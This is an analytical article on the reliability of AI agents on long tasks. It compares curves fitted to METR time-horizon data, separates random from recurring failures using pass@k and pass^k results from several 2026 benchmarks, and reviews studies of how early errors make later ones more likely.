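40 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5) = 40 × 0.0145 = 0.58 hours, or 35 minutes.

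A 400-hour task is ten half-lives long, so the chance of success is 2^−10, or about 0.1 percent.

For the Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the same fraction has to be raised to the power 1/0.6:

40 × 0.0145^(1/0.6) = 40 × 0.00086 = 0.034 hours, or about 2 minutes.

On the 400-hour task, (400/40)^0.6 is 3.98, and 2^−3.98 is about 6 percent.

METR's logistic curve is called log-logistic when the horizontal axis shows time instead of its logarithm. It needs a slope, β, and a fair comparison picks the slope that gives the same 80 percent horizon as the Weibull curve. That horizon is 40 × 0.322^(1/0.6), or 6.05 hours, which is 40 hours divided by 6.61. In a log-logistic curve the ratio between the two horizons is 4^(1/β), so β is ln(4)/ln(6.61), or 0.734. The 99 percent horizon is then

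40 × (1/0.99 − 1)^(1/0.734) = 40 × 0.0019 = 0.076 hours, or about 5 minutes,

and the chance of success on the 400-hour task is 1/(1 + 10^0.734), or about 16 percent.

| | Exponential | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.734 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent horizon | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 99 percent horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 90 percent horizon | 6.1 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.0 hours |
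| 80 percent horizon | 12.9 hours | 6.0 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 84 percent | 74 percent | 73 percent |
| Success on an 80-hour task | 25 percent | 35 percent | 38 percent |
| Success on a 400-hour task | 0.1 percent | 6 percent | 16 percent |

On a 10-hour task, the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by about half a percentage point, too little for any realistic test suite to detect. On a 400-hour task, one curve predicts a 6 percent success rate and the other 16 percent. Distinguishing those rates would take about 60 tasks of that length. Timing one person on each would take 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work.

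The shape parameter matters as much as the choice of curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton's estimates for the best models range from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon would be 22 minutes instead of two, and the chance of success on the 400-hour task would be 0.4 percent instead of 6 percent.

For a given 50 percent horizon, a falling hazard rate implies that an agent will succeed more often on tasks much longer than the horizon than it would with a constant rate, but that the tasks it can do with high reliability are shorter. Under the exponential curve, an agent's 50 percent horizon has to be about 70 times the length of a task for the agent to do the task 99 percent of the time. Under the log-logistic curve in the example, it has to be about 520 times as long, and under the Weibull curve about 1,160 times. If the horizon doubles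 every 3.6 months, the delay between 50 and 99 percent reliability on a task is 22 months under the exponential curve, about 33 under the log-logistic and about 37 under the Weibull.

Ord reports that the log-logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and that the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. The gap in the example is much smaller because the example gives both curves the same 80 percent horizon. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain".

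The same difficulty appears in other data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied both an exponential curve and METR's logistic to models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons, even though they predict very different results on very long tasks.

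### METR's comparison of curves

In March 2026, METR tried about ten alternatives to its own curve. For recent models, reasonable choices lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent and raised the 80 percent horizon by up to 100 percent. Most of these results stayed within METR's existing confidence intervals.

The changes come mainly from occasional failures on easy tasks, which flatten the fitted curve. The fitting procedure minimizes the sum of a penalty for each result, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave that result. A failure adds 0.69 if the curve predicted even odds of success, but 6.9 if it predicted 99.9 percent. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore outweigh many ordinary results, and the easiest way to reduce the total is to flatten the whole curve. The data include no tasks over 30 hours that would lower the curve again at the long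 end.

Several of METR's alternatives dealt with this directly. One capped the chance of success at 99.5 percent, so that even a trivial task had at least a 0.5 percent chance of failure. Another minimised squared errors, which limits the penalty for any single failure. Others dropped the formula and averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length. METR also fitted a logistic curve with one slope for all models.

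METR tested the curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each curve to a model's results on the rest, and predicting the model's results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures. The Weibull curve and most of the other logistic curves came next, with similar errors. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer Weibull or log-logistic, but it suggests that a slope estimated separately for each model contains more noise than information. A model's own fitted curve is therefore not enough to show that the model is unusually dependable for its 50 percent horizon.

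The curves also moved closer together when METR corrected for errors in the task lengths. After the correction, four of them put Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon between 1 hour 14 minutes and 1 hour 30 minutes.

A related limitation affects every published 80 percent horizon. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explains that a curve with two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of the data separately. If a model gets better at tasks it used to complete only a fifth of the time, the curve flattens and the 80 percent horizon can fall, even though the model hasn't become worse at any task.

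### A curve with a flat stretch

Nguyen and Fithian tried a more flexible approach in October 2026. They kept the common slope but replaced the logarithm of task length with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. They used the same spline for all 26 models in the data and required that it never fall as tasks got longer. METR had previously tried a separate spline for each model, but this didn't improve its predictions, probably because a single model has too few results to determine such a flexible curve.

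Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions on held-out task families, and both did better than the common-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which fall within the 2-to-30-minute range where difficulty barely increases. For the strongest models, the new curves and the old one are nearly the same, so the spline doesn't resolve the disagreement in the worked example.

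A steadily falling hazard rate is harder to believe if success hardly drops between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. The hazard rate there would be close to zero, and it would have to rise again afterwards for success to fall on longer tasks. Neither a Weibull curve with a shape below 1 nor a log-logistic curve with a slope below 1 allows that rise. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in advance to expect the roughly straight relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time to continue past 30 hours. The next part of the curve could be unusually flat or steep.

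### Why a falling hazard rate need not mean that agents recover

An agent's hazard rate can fall because the agent learns how a project works and repairs its early mistakes. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same decline even when agents do neither.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 hours. The hazard rate is constant within each task. On 20-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 87 percent of the easy ones and 25 percent of the hard ones, for an average of 56 percent. On 40-hour tasks, it succeeds at 76 and 6 percent, for an average of 41 percent. If there were only one kind of task, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing 56 percent to 31 percent. The average hazard rate among tasks still running falls from 3.8 percent per hour at the start to 0.7 percent at 80 hours, because nearly all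 the hard tasks have failed by then.

Ord pointed out this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao has since proved that some mixture of constant-hazard tasks would produce exactly any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, or any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less. The log-logistic slope is 1 or less whenever the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. Opus 4.6 meets this condition, since its 80 percent horizon is about a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. The same curves can also arise when the hazard rate rises within every task, if the tasks differ enough. In one of Zhao's simulations every task had a constant hazard rate, yet a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53, lower than the value of about 0.6 that Ord found persuasive.

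Tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, though it is unclear by how much. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, modelled these differences and estimated two 80 percent horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon was 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Moss concluded that METR's figure of 15 minutes was far too high. METR staff replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew the claim that the curve described only tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. He or she suspected that Moss's model included errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences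 in difficulty.

The distinction between recovery and mixture matters for long projects that contain several kinds of work. In the example above, the agent succeeds at 29 percent of 80-hour tasks, almost all of them easy. If an 80-hour project instead consists of 40 easy hours and 40 hard ones, the agent's chance of success is 0.76 × 0.06, or about 5 percent. The flat tail of the average curve doesn't apply to this project, because the agent must complete the hard part as well as the easy one.

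Running the same task repeatedly can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed in two separate runs of a 20-hour task as in one run of a 40-hour task of the same kind, because the total hazard is the same. In the example, both chances are 41 percent. If the hazard rate falls within tasks, the longer task has to be more than twice as long for the chances to be equal, and if the rate rises, less than twice as long.

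Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate. Across hundreds of combinations of model and method, no confidence interval lay entirely on the falling side. For the median model in the 228-task suite, the single task had to be about 1.6 times as long, which points to a rising hazard rate. But the evidence for a rise is fragile, because when Zhao used only the tasks in that suite with measured human times, none of the leading models' results ruled out a constant rate. Zhao also cites an anonymous 2026 paper that independently reached a closely related conclusion, with corrected Weibull shapes above 1.

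The test still relies on a short task being like the beginning of a long one. Zhao checked this assumption on an artificial task in which a model starts with a number and repeatedly multiplies and adds, using values from two lists. The 48-step version began with the same steps as the 24-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists in the prompt. A larger open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same pattern at 48 and 96 steps.

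If agent tasks behave like this, long tasks are harder from the first minute, and comparing repeated runs will suggest a rising hazard rate even where there is none. Zhao could test the premise without this assumption by looking within the 48-step runs. If the hazard rate were constant, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. The actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower, so on this task errors accumulated much faster in the second half, at least for some of the problems. The task involved no tools, and the result is weak evidence of how a stronger agent would behave during a week of programming.

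### What can be extrapolated

The choice of curve makes little difference compared with the uncertainty in the horizon, at least for task lengths METR has tested and success rates between about 20 and 80 percent. A user whose agent has a 40-hour horizon on similar tasks can expect it to complete roughly three-quarters of 10-hour tasks.

A 99 percent horizon estimated from the same data depends mostly on which curve is fitted. METR estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than its whole Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains. For short, repetitive work, an employer can test reliability directly. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so doing so is good evidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 percent.

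For very long tasks, the exponential curve gives the most pessimistic forecast, more pessimistic than the data justify. With a half-life of twelve hours, Opus 4.6 would have about a one in 10,000 chance of completing a 160-hour task, while METR's curve for the same model gives about 18 percent. Cotra reports that, of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite estimated to take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. She also notes that agents have built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' horizons would suggest. These projects were very well specified, so they may come from the easy end of the mixture.

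Forecasts of future horizons have a similar problem. Moss fitted four growth trends to METR's results, and all four matched the past data about equally well. The exponential trend reaches a one-month 50 percent horizon in September 2028, and an accelerating trend reaches it in November 2027. If the leading models already have a one-week horizon and it doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach one month around the middle of 2027, earlier than either trend predicts.

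Horizons also carry over poorly to other kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track the hours of work involved. For projects that last months or years, it is unclear what a horizon means. People who work on something for three years talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager, but METR's suite has no tasks that involve talking to a human. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can replace someone who gets that feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone.

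## Whether failures are random or recur on the same tasks

Two agents can both pass 50 percent of their runs but fail in different ways. One has an even chance of passing each task, so its failures are random and nobody can tell beforehand which runs will fail. The other always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its failures are systematic, meaning that they recur whenever the task does. A benchmark that runs each task once would score both agents at about 50 percent.

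### pass@k and pass^k

Running each task several times separates the two agents. Researchers then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, credits pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of simulated customer service. If an agent passes a particular task with probability p, and its runs at that task are independent, then

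pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score on each measure is the average over all its tasks. With five runs per task, the coin-flip agent has a pass@5 of 97 percent and a pass^5 of 3 percent. The all-or-nothing agent scores 50 percent on both, regardless of the number of runs.

The second formula is the one for compounding errors, with runs in place of steps. It applies to one task at a time, and the average of p^k over many tasks is generally higher than the average success rate raised to the power k. With two runs, the difference has a simple form:

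pass^2 = m² + v

where m is the average success rate and v is the variance of p across tasks. The coin-flip agent has no variance, so its pass^2 is 25 percent. For the all-or-nothing agent v is 0.25, the most it can be at that average, and pass^2 is 50 percent. Variation between tasks raises pass^k and lowers pass@k. It also makes failures correlated across the benchmark, even if runs at any one task are independent, because a task that has just defeated an agent is more likely than average to be one it can't do.

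### GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon

Real agents' failures are partly random and partly recur on the same tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its estimated 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent passed about a third of these tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the others.

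Suppose it has an even chance on each task in the mixed group. Over five runs,

pass@5 = 1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^5) = 66 percent

pass^5 = 1/3 + 1/3 × 0.5^5 = 34 percent

If the agent had an even chance of succeeding on every task, pass@5 would be 97 percent and pass^5 would be 3 percent. Here, further runs change little, because a third of the tasks always fail and a third always succeed, so pass@k can never rise above 67 percent and pass^k can never fall below 33 percent.

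METR usually runs each task six times, so "every time" means six out of six. If an agent had a 50 percent chance on every task, 97 percent of tasks would show mixed results, so luck can't explain the split into thirds. But an agent with a 90 percent chance on a task passes all six runs 53 percent of the time. GPT-5 would probably sometimes fail some of the tasks it "always" passed, and with more runs it would probably pass some of the "impossible" ones.

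Each third also has very few tasks, five at most. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on a discussion forum, counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in METR's original suite, which produced the figure of 2 hours 17 minutes.

The same post describes what looks like a systematic failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60 percent of its runs on tasks of one to two hours and none on tasks of two to four hours. The longer group had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model in skills useful to attackers. If so, the model failed those tasks because of their subject, but METR fitted its curve as if the cause were their length.

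### Equal scores, unequal consistency

Newer benchmarks use more tasks and repeat each one more often. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A simulated user answered the agent's questions, and a program then checked whether the agent had changed the right records and no others.

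GPT-6 Astra passed 58 percent of its runs and Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, passed 57 percent. But Astra passed 47 percent of the tasks on all 20 runs, and Kimi-K3 only 18 percent. It follows that Astra passed about 21 percent of its runs on the tasks it failed at least once, so its failures were mostly on tasks it could rarely do. Kimi-K3 passed about 48 percent of its runs on the tasks it failed at least once, which made up about four-fifths of the benchmark.

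Kimi-K3 solved 94 percent of the tasks at least once. The 6 percent it never solved account for only about a seventh of its failures, and the rest were on tasks it solved in other attempts.

In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to fill in audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they checked and what they concluded. Each of the 45 tasks would take an auditor an estimated two to twelve hours. An agent passes only if it gets every item on a checklist right, and the checklists average ten items. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each task eight times and passed 69 percent of its runs. It passed 20 tasks every time, 19 some of the time and six never, a split fairly close to METR's thirds.

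The last column of the table shows what pass^k would be if the model had the same chance on every task.

| Test | Model | Single run | All runs | All runs, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 percent | 47.5 percent | under 0.1 percent |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 percent | 46.9 percent | under 0.1 percent |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4 percent | 17.6 percent | under 0.1 percent |
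| Business tasks, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 percent | 10.9 percent | under 0.1 percent |
| Auditing, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.2 percent | 44.4 percent | 5 percent |
| Auditing, 8 runs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.8 percent | 31.1 percent | 4 percent |
| Auditing, 8 runs | Kimi K3 | 28.9 percent | 0 percent | under 0.1 percent |
| Auditing, 8 runs | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5 percent | 18 percent | under 0.1 percent |

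Even Kimi K3, the more erratic of the two models on business tasks, had failures there that were far from randomly spread. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 runs on only about one task in 67,000. A single-run score is a poor guide to whether a model's failures are random or recur on the same tasks. In auditing, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly lower than Kimi K3, but it had eight tasks that it never failed, and Kimi K3 had none.

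*BizAgentBench* (2026), another test of agents on business work, shows the effect with only three runs per task. A run counts as a success only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and leaves protected things alone. GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 61 percent of single runs. It succeeded in all three runs on 40 percent of tasks, but that figure would have been 23 percent if all tasks had been equally hard.

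A pass^k of zero doesn't by itself prove that failures are systematic. Kimi K3's audit results show that an agent can pass nearly a third of its runs without passing any task every time. The evidence is stronger when pass@k is zero too. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks in one category. In another category, with 48 tasks, it passed 31 percent of them on every attempt and 54 percent at least once.

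### Easy questions

Models with very high scores can also be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4.

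Each of the five models gave at least one right answer in every task family, but their failures were not spread evenly. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The kinds of errors a model is likely to make can therefore be fairly predictable, even when no one can tell which attempt will fail.

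The scores probably understate consistency on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The test also requires single answers, with no tools and no long runs in which an agent might notice a mistake.

### Has consistency improved?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at whether agents have become more consistent as they have become more accurate. The group, which includes Arvind Narayanan, is at Princeton. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

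(2p − 1)²

where p is now the share of runs that the agent passed. A task scores 1 if every run had the same result and 0 if the results split evenly. Always failing scores as well as always passing, so this measures repeatability and nothing else. With five runs per task, a coin-flip agent would average 0.2, because some tasks come out lopsided by luck. An agent with METR's thirds would average about 0.73.

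The group ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all models and improved little over the two years, though accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

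Where a model allowed it, the group set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words, to zero. The results still varied. Tiny rounding differences on the servers, which depend partly on how busy they are, can change the course of a run, so a user can't eliminate random failures just by lowering the temperature. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 suggests that consistency now differs a good deal even between models of similar accuracy.

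Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy guarantees consistency only when accuracy is perfect. Below that, higher accuracy still makes the pattern of failures matter less, at least over a few runs. An agent that passes 58 percent of single runs could have a pass^20 anywhere from almost zero, if its failures are random, to 58 percent, if they always recur on the same tasks. At 99 percent, the range narrows to between 82 and 99 percent. Over 300 runs, however, the range at 99 percent is 5 to 99 percent, and an agent that processes invoices gets through 300 runs very quickly.

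### What this means for an agent working alone

Whether failures are random or systematic makes no difference to the chance of completing a project made up of many different tasks, each attempted once. If ten tasks are picked at random from a large collection, the coin-flip agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. The all-or-nothing agent has the same chance, because all ten have to come from the half it can do. The compounding argument therefore still holds when failures are systematic, provided the work is varied and nobody has chosen it to suit the agent.

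The pattern of failures matters when a project repeats the same task. Over ten repetitions, the coin-flip agent's chance of success is still 1 in 1,024, while the all-or-nothing agent's is one in two. The pattern also matters when the agent can try again. With a verifier to catch its failures, a coin-flip agent needs two attempts per task on average, but the all-or-nothing agent will never get past the first task it can't do. The usefulness of retries and of votes among several runs depends on this difference. Pass@k is also the relevant figure when a single success at something harmful would be enough. Kimi-K3 solves nearly every task some of the time, which is very useful to an employer who can check the results cheaply but not very useful to one who can't.

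Random failures average out over a large volume of work. An agent that mishandles a random 2 percent of invoices will get 200 in 10,000 wrong, give or take 14 or so, and a business can plan for that. Suppose instead that it mishandles every invoice in a foreign currency, and these make up 2 percent of the total. The expected number is the same, but if the company takes on more foreign suppliers and the share rises to 20 percent, the agent will get 2,000 wrong. Running more copies of the agent won't help, because every copy makes the same mistake.

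Switching to a different model may not help either. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models each answered 2,876 questions three times. For 16 percent of the questions, no model gave a correct answer on any try. But some systematic failures may be due to errors in the test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

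People can find systematic failures before they hand over the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that always succeeds on the same 60 percent of tasks is far easier to manage than one that succeeds 60 percent of the time on every task, because developers can debug the failures and users can keep the agent away from those tasks. Huang and colleagues had auditors look for recurring mistakes in the agents' workpapers. Some agents read only the most obvious document and concluded that the details they needed didn't exist. Others relied on a client's own list of payments instead of a bank statement, or used whatever was available to fill in a procedure they should have left open. An audit firm that knows about these mistakes can give those parts of the job to a person.

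Making such a map takes several runs on each kind of task. An agent that passes a task half the time will pass it five times in a row only 3 percent of the time. Even after six passes in six trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 39 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The real work also has to resemble the trials, and Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did worse when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning.

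Agents are unreliable at identifying their own failures. When the Princeton group asked models to rate their confidence after each customer-service task, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records, so an employer who watched only for error messages would have missed them.

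## Whether early errors make later errors more likely

The formula p^n assumes that a mistake at one step of a run doesn't affect later steps. One reason to doubt this is that an agent's context, the text its model reads before each action, includes the agent's earlier actions and their results. Its mistakes therefore become part of the input for its later actions.

Agents make more mistakes at every step of a hard task, so mistakes will cluster in some runs even if none of them causes another. Counting mistakes therefore isn't enough to tell whether early ones make later ones more likely. A good test has to vary the early mistakes while keeping the task the same.

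### The running-sum experiment

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published a test that removes almost everything difficult about an agent's work. They gave a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out any reasoning. The model needed no plan, because it was given each word to look up, and no outside knowledge, because the dictionary stayed in its context.

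The experiment covered four sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma3, open models from Alibaba and Google, with 100 runs of each model. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate, that would take about a 4.5 percent chance of error per turn, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect first answers.

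Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when each step required only looking up numbers or only adding pairs of them. The errors came from having to keep a running total while doing both.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A mistake on turn 5 therefore doesn't count again on turn 6. This score also fell as the runs went on.

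### Length or mistakes

During such a run, the context gets longer and the number of mistakes in it grows. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues gave each model an invented record of its own past answers, controlled how many of the totals were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

When the record contained no mistakes, any loss of accuracy had to come from its length. Smaller models got worse, but models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the record contained mistakes, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as the number of mistakes increased. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors after seeing its own. Larger models also showed this tendency. Language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, and after a string of wrong totals, another wrong total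 fits the pattern. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, including patterns of errors.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors, at least in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards teaches a model to produce the right result instead of the most likely continuation. They also noticed that the reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

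Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models couldn't reliably add up more than about six words at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at 80 percent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If errors were independent, those figures would mean one uncorrected error in about 9,800 additions for GPT-5 and one in about 1,900 for Claude. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

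Self-conditioning doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B's score fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A run counted as failed at its first mistake, and until then there were no earlier mistakes in the record to influence the model. The same is true of Zhao's 48-step arithmetic runs, in which flawless second halves were much rarer than flawless first halves. In both cases the error rate must have risen for some other reason, such as a longer context. Self-conditioning affects the success rate only when an agent can still succeed after its first mistake.

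### One mistake carried forward

A mistake can also spoil later results without making the agent any less accurate. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, on a 400-step bookkeeping task. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, copy a code, add two numbers and flag any code it had seen before.

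The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one count in the model's own record, making it 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. Every count it reported after that was wrong, but by the turn-by-turn score that Sinha and colleagues used, nearly every step would have been right because the model kept adding one. When Serval put the correct count before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

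The model did get worse at flagging repeated codes. Its hazard rate on this part of the task rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1 percent afterwards. But it was no worse at spotting codes it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. It missed repeats of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could only occur late in a run, and it increasingly flagged new codes as old ones. So the rate rose partly because the later steps were harder, with more to remember.

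Inherited errors are common in longer tasks. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, 52 percent of GPT-5.4's failures were of types specific to long tasks, and the share reached 69 percent for other models. The most common of these was the cascade error, in which the agent handles the current turn correctly but builds on a wrong result from an earlier one.

### Failed actions in an agent's history

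When an agent's action fails, it usually gets an error message. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these messages help in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to find and move objects. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 40 percent of runs that contained no failed commands, but in under 7 percent of runs where failed commands and their error messages made up at least 40 percent of the history.

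Harder tasks could explain most of that gap. The researchers therefore stopped runs partway, inserted one to three failed commands that changed nothing in the household, and let the agent continue with the same number of actions left. For comparison, they inserted neutral text of the same length.

| Turns inserted | Point in the run | Loss from failed commands | Loss from neutral text | Difference |
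|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a quarter of the way | 4.7 points | 0.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 1 | halfway | 4.3 points | 2.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 2 | a quarter of the way | 5.7 points | 3.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 2 | halfway | 6.0 points | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | a quarter of the way | 8.2 points | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 3 | halfway | 8.8 points | 5.9 points | 2.9 points |

Failures in an agent's history cause later failures, but the effect is only two to four percentage points, and with three insertions the extra length did more harm than the failures. Planted failures may understate the problem, since an agent's real failures often come from a misunderstanding it still has. Deleting an agent's last two real failures raised success by 14 to 20 points, though this also shortened the history.

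In the same household, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 80.5 percent of runs without a failed command and 33.3 percent of runs with at least one. No one has determined how much of this raw difference the failed commands caused.

Early errors make later errors more likely partly because models copy them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models repeated a failed tool call word for word on 19 percent of items after seeing it fail, though they had never written that call as their first choice before the failure. Most of the effect came from the call's presence in the transcript, and very little came from the wording of the error message.

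Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collect similar evidence from other agents. In repeated runs of the same tool-use tasks, when one call left the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to leave it too. GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time overall, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. They also cite a study in which early signs of trouble hardly distinguished failing runs from passing runs of the same task, which suggests that task difficulty explains much of such patterns.

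### Newer models

Later work suggests that reasoning reduces self-conditioning but does not eliminate it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve a problem after a conversation in which they appeared to have already answered it wrongly. The earlier wrong answers cut accuracy on spatial reasoning problems by an average of 37 percent. In coding, five wrong answers cut it by 36 percent, though the model had failed all of these problems on its first attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse, even though it reasons before answering.

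This is a harsher test than the running sum, where the old answers belonged to earlier turns. Here the model sees a wrong answer to the question it has to solve and isn't told that it's wrong. But models also repeat answers when they have evidence against them. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos as new clues arrived. When a clue ruled out a model's previous answer, four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, repeated the answer 15 to 29 percent of the time, and fourteen open models did so 29 to 65 percent of the time.

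Errors can also spread further in longer reasoning. According to *FoE* (2026), once a wrong value enters a model's reasoning, later steps reuse it, and apparent corrections often change the wording but keep the value. The first solution a model reaches in a long piece of reasoning therefore tends to be better than later ones.

Training can weaken the effect. Nam and colleagues trained three small models using reinforcement learning with planted wrong answers. These models were 43 percent more accurate on records containing mistakes than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but they weren't reliably better at correcting their own wrong answers over several turns.

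None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or the other leading models of late 2026. The effect was weaker in frontier models than in open ones, but GPT-5.4 still showed it.

### Where long runs break

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied more realistic work. Their benchmark, HORIZON, has over 700 tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. They lengthened tasks in controlled stages by inserting more necessary actions or joining several tasks together. They measured a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted actions didn't make the task count as longer.

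In over 3,100 runs, mainly with GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, the success rate held steady or fell gradually at first as tasks were extended, then dropped sharply towards zero. The sharp drop came after very few extensions on web tasks and after more on operating-system and database tasks.

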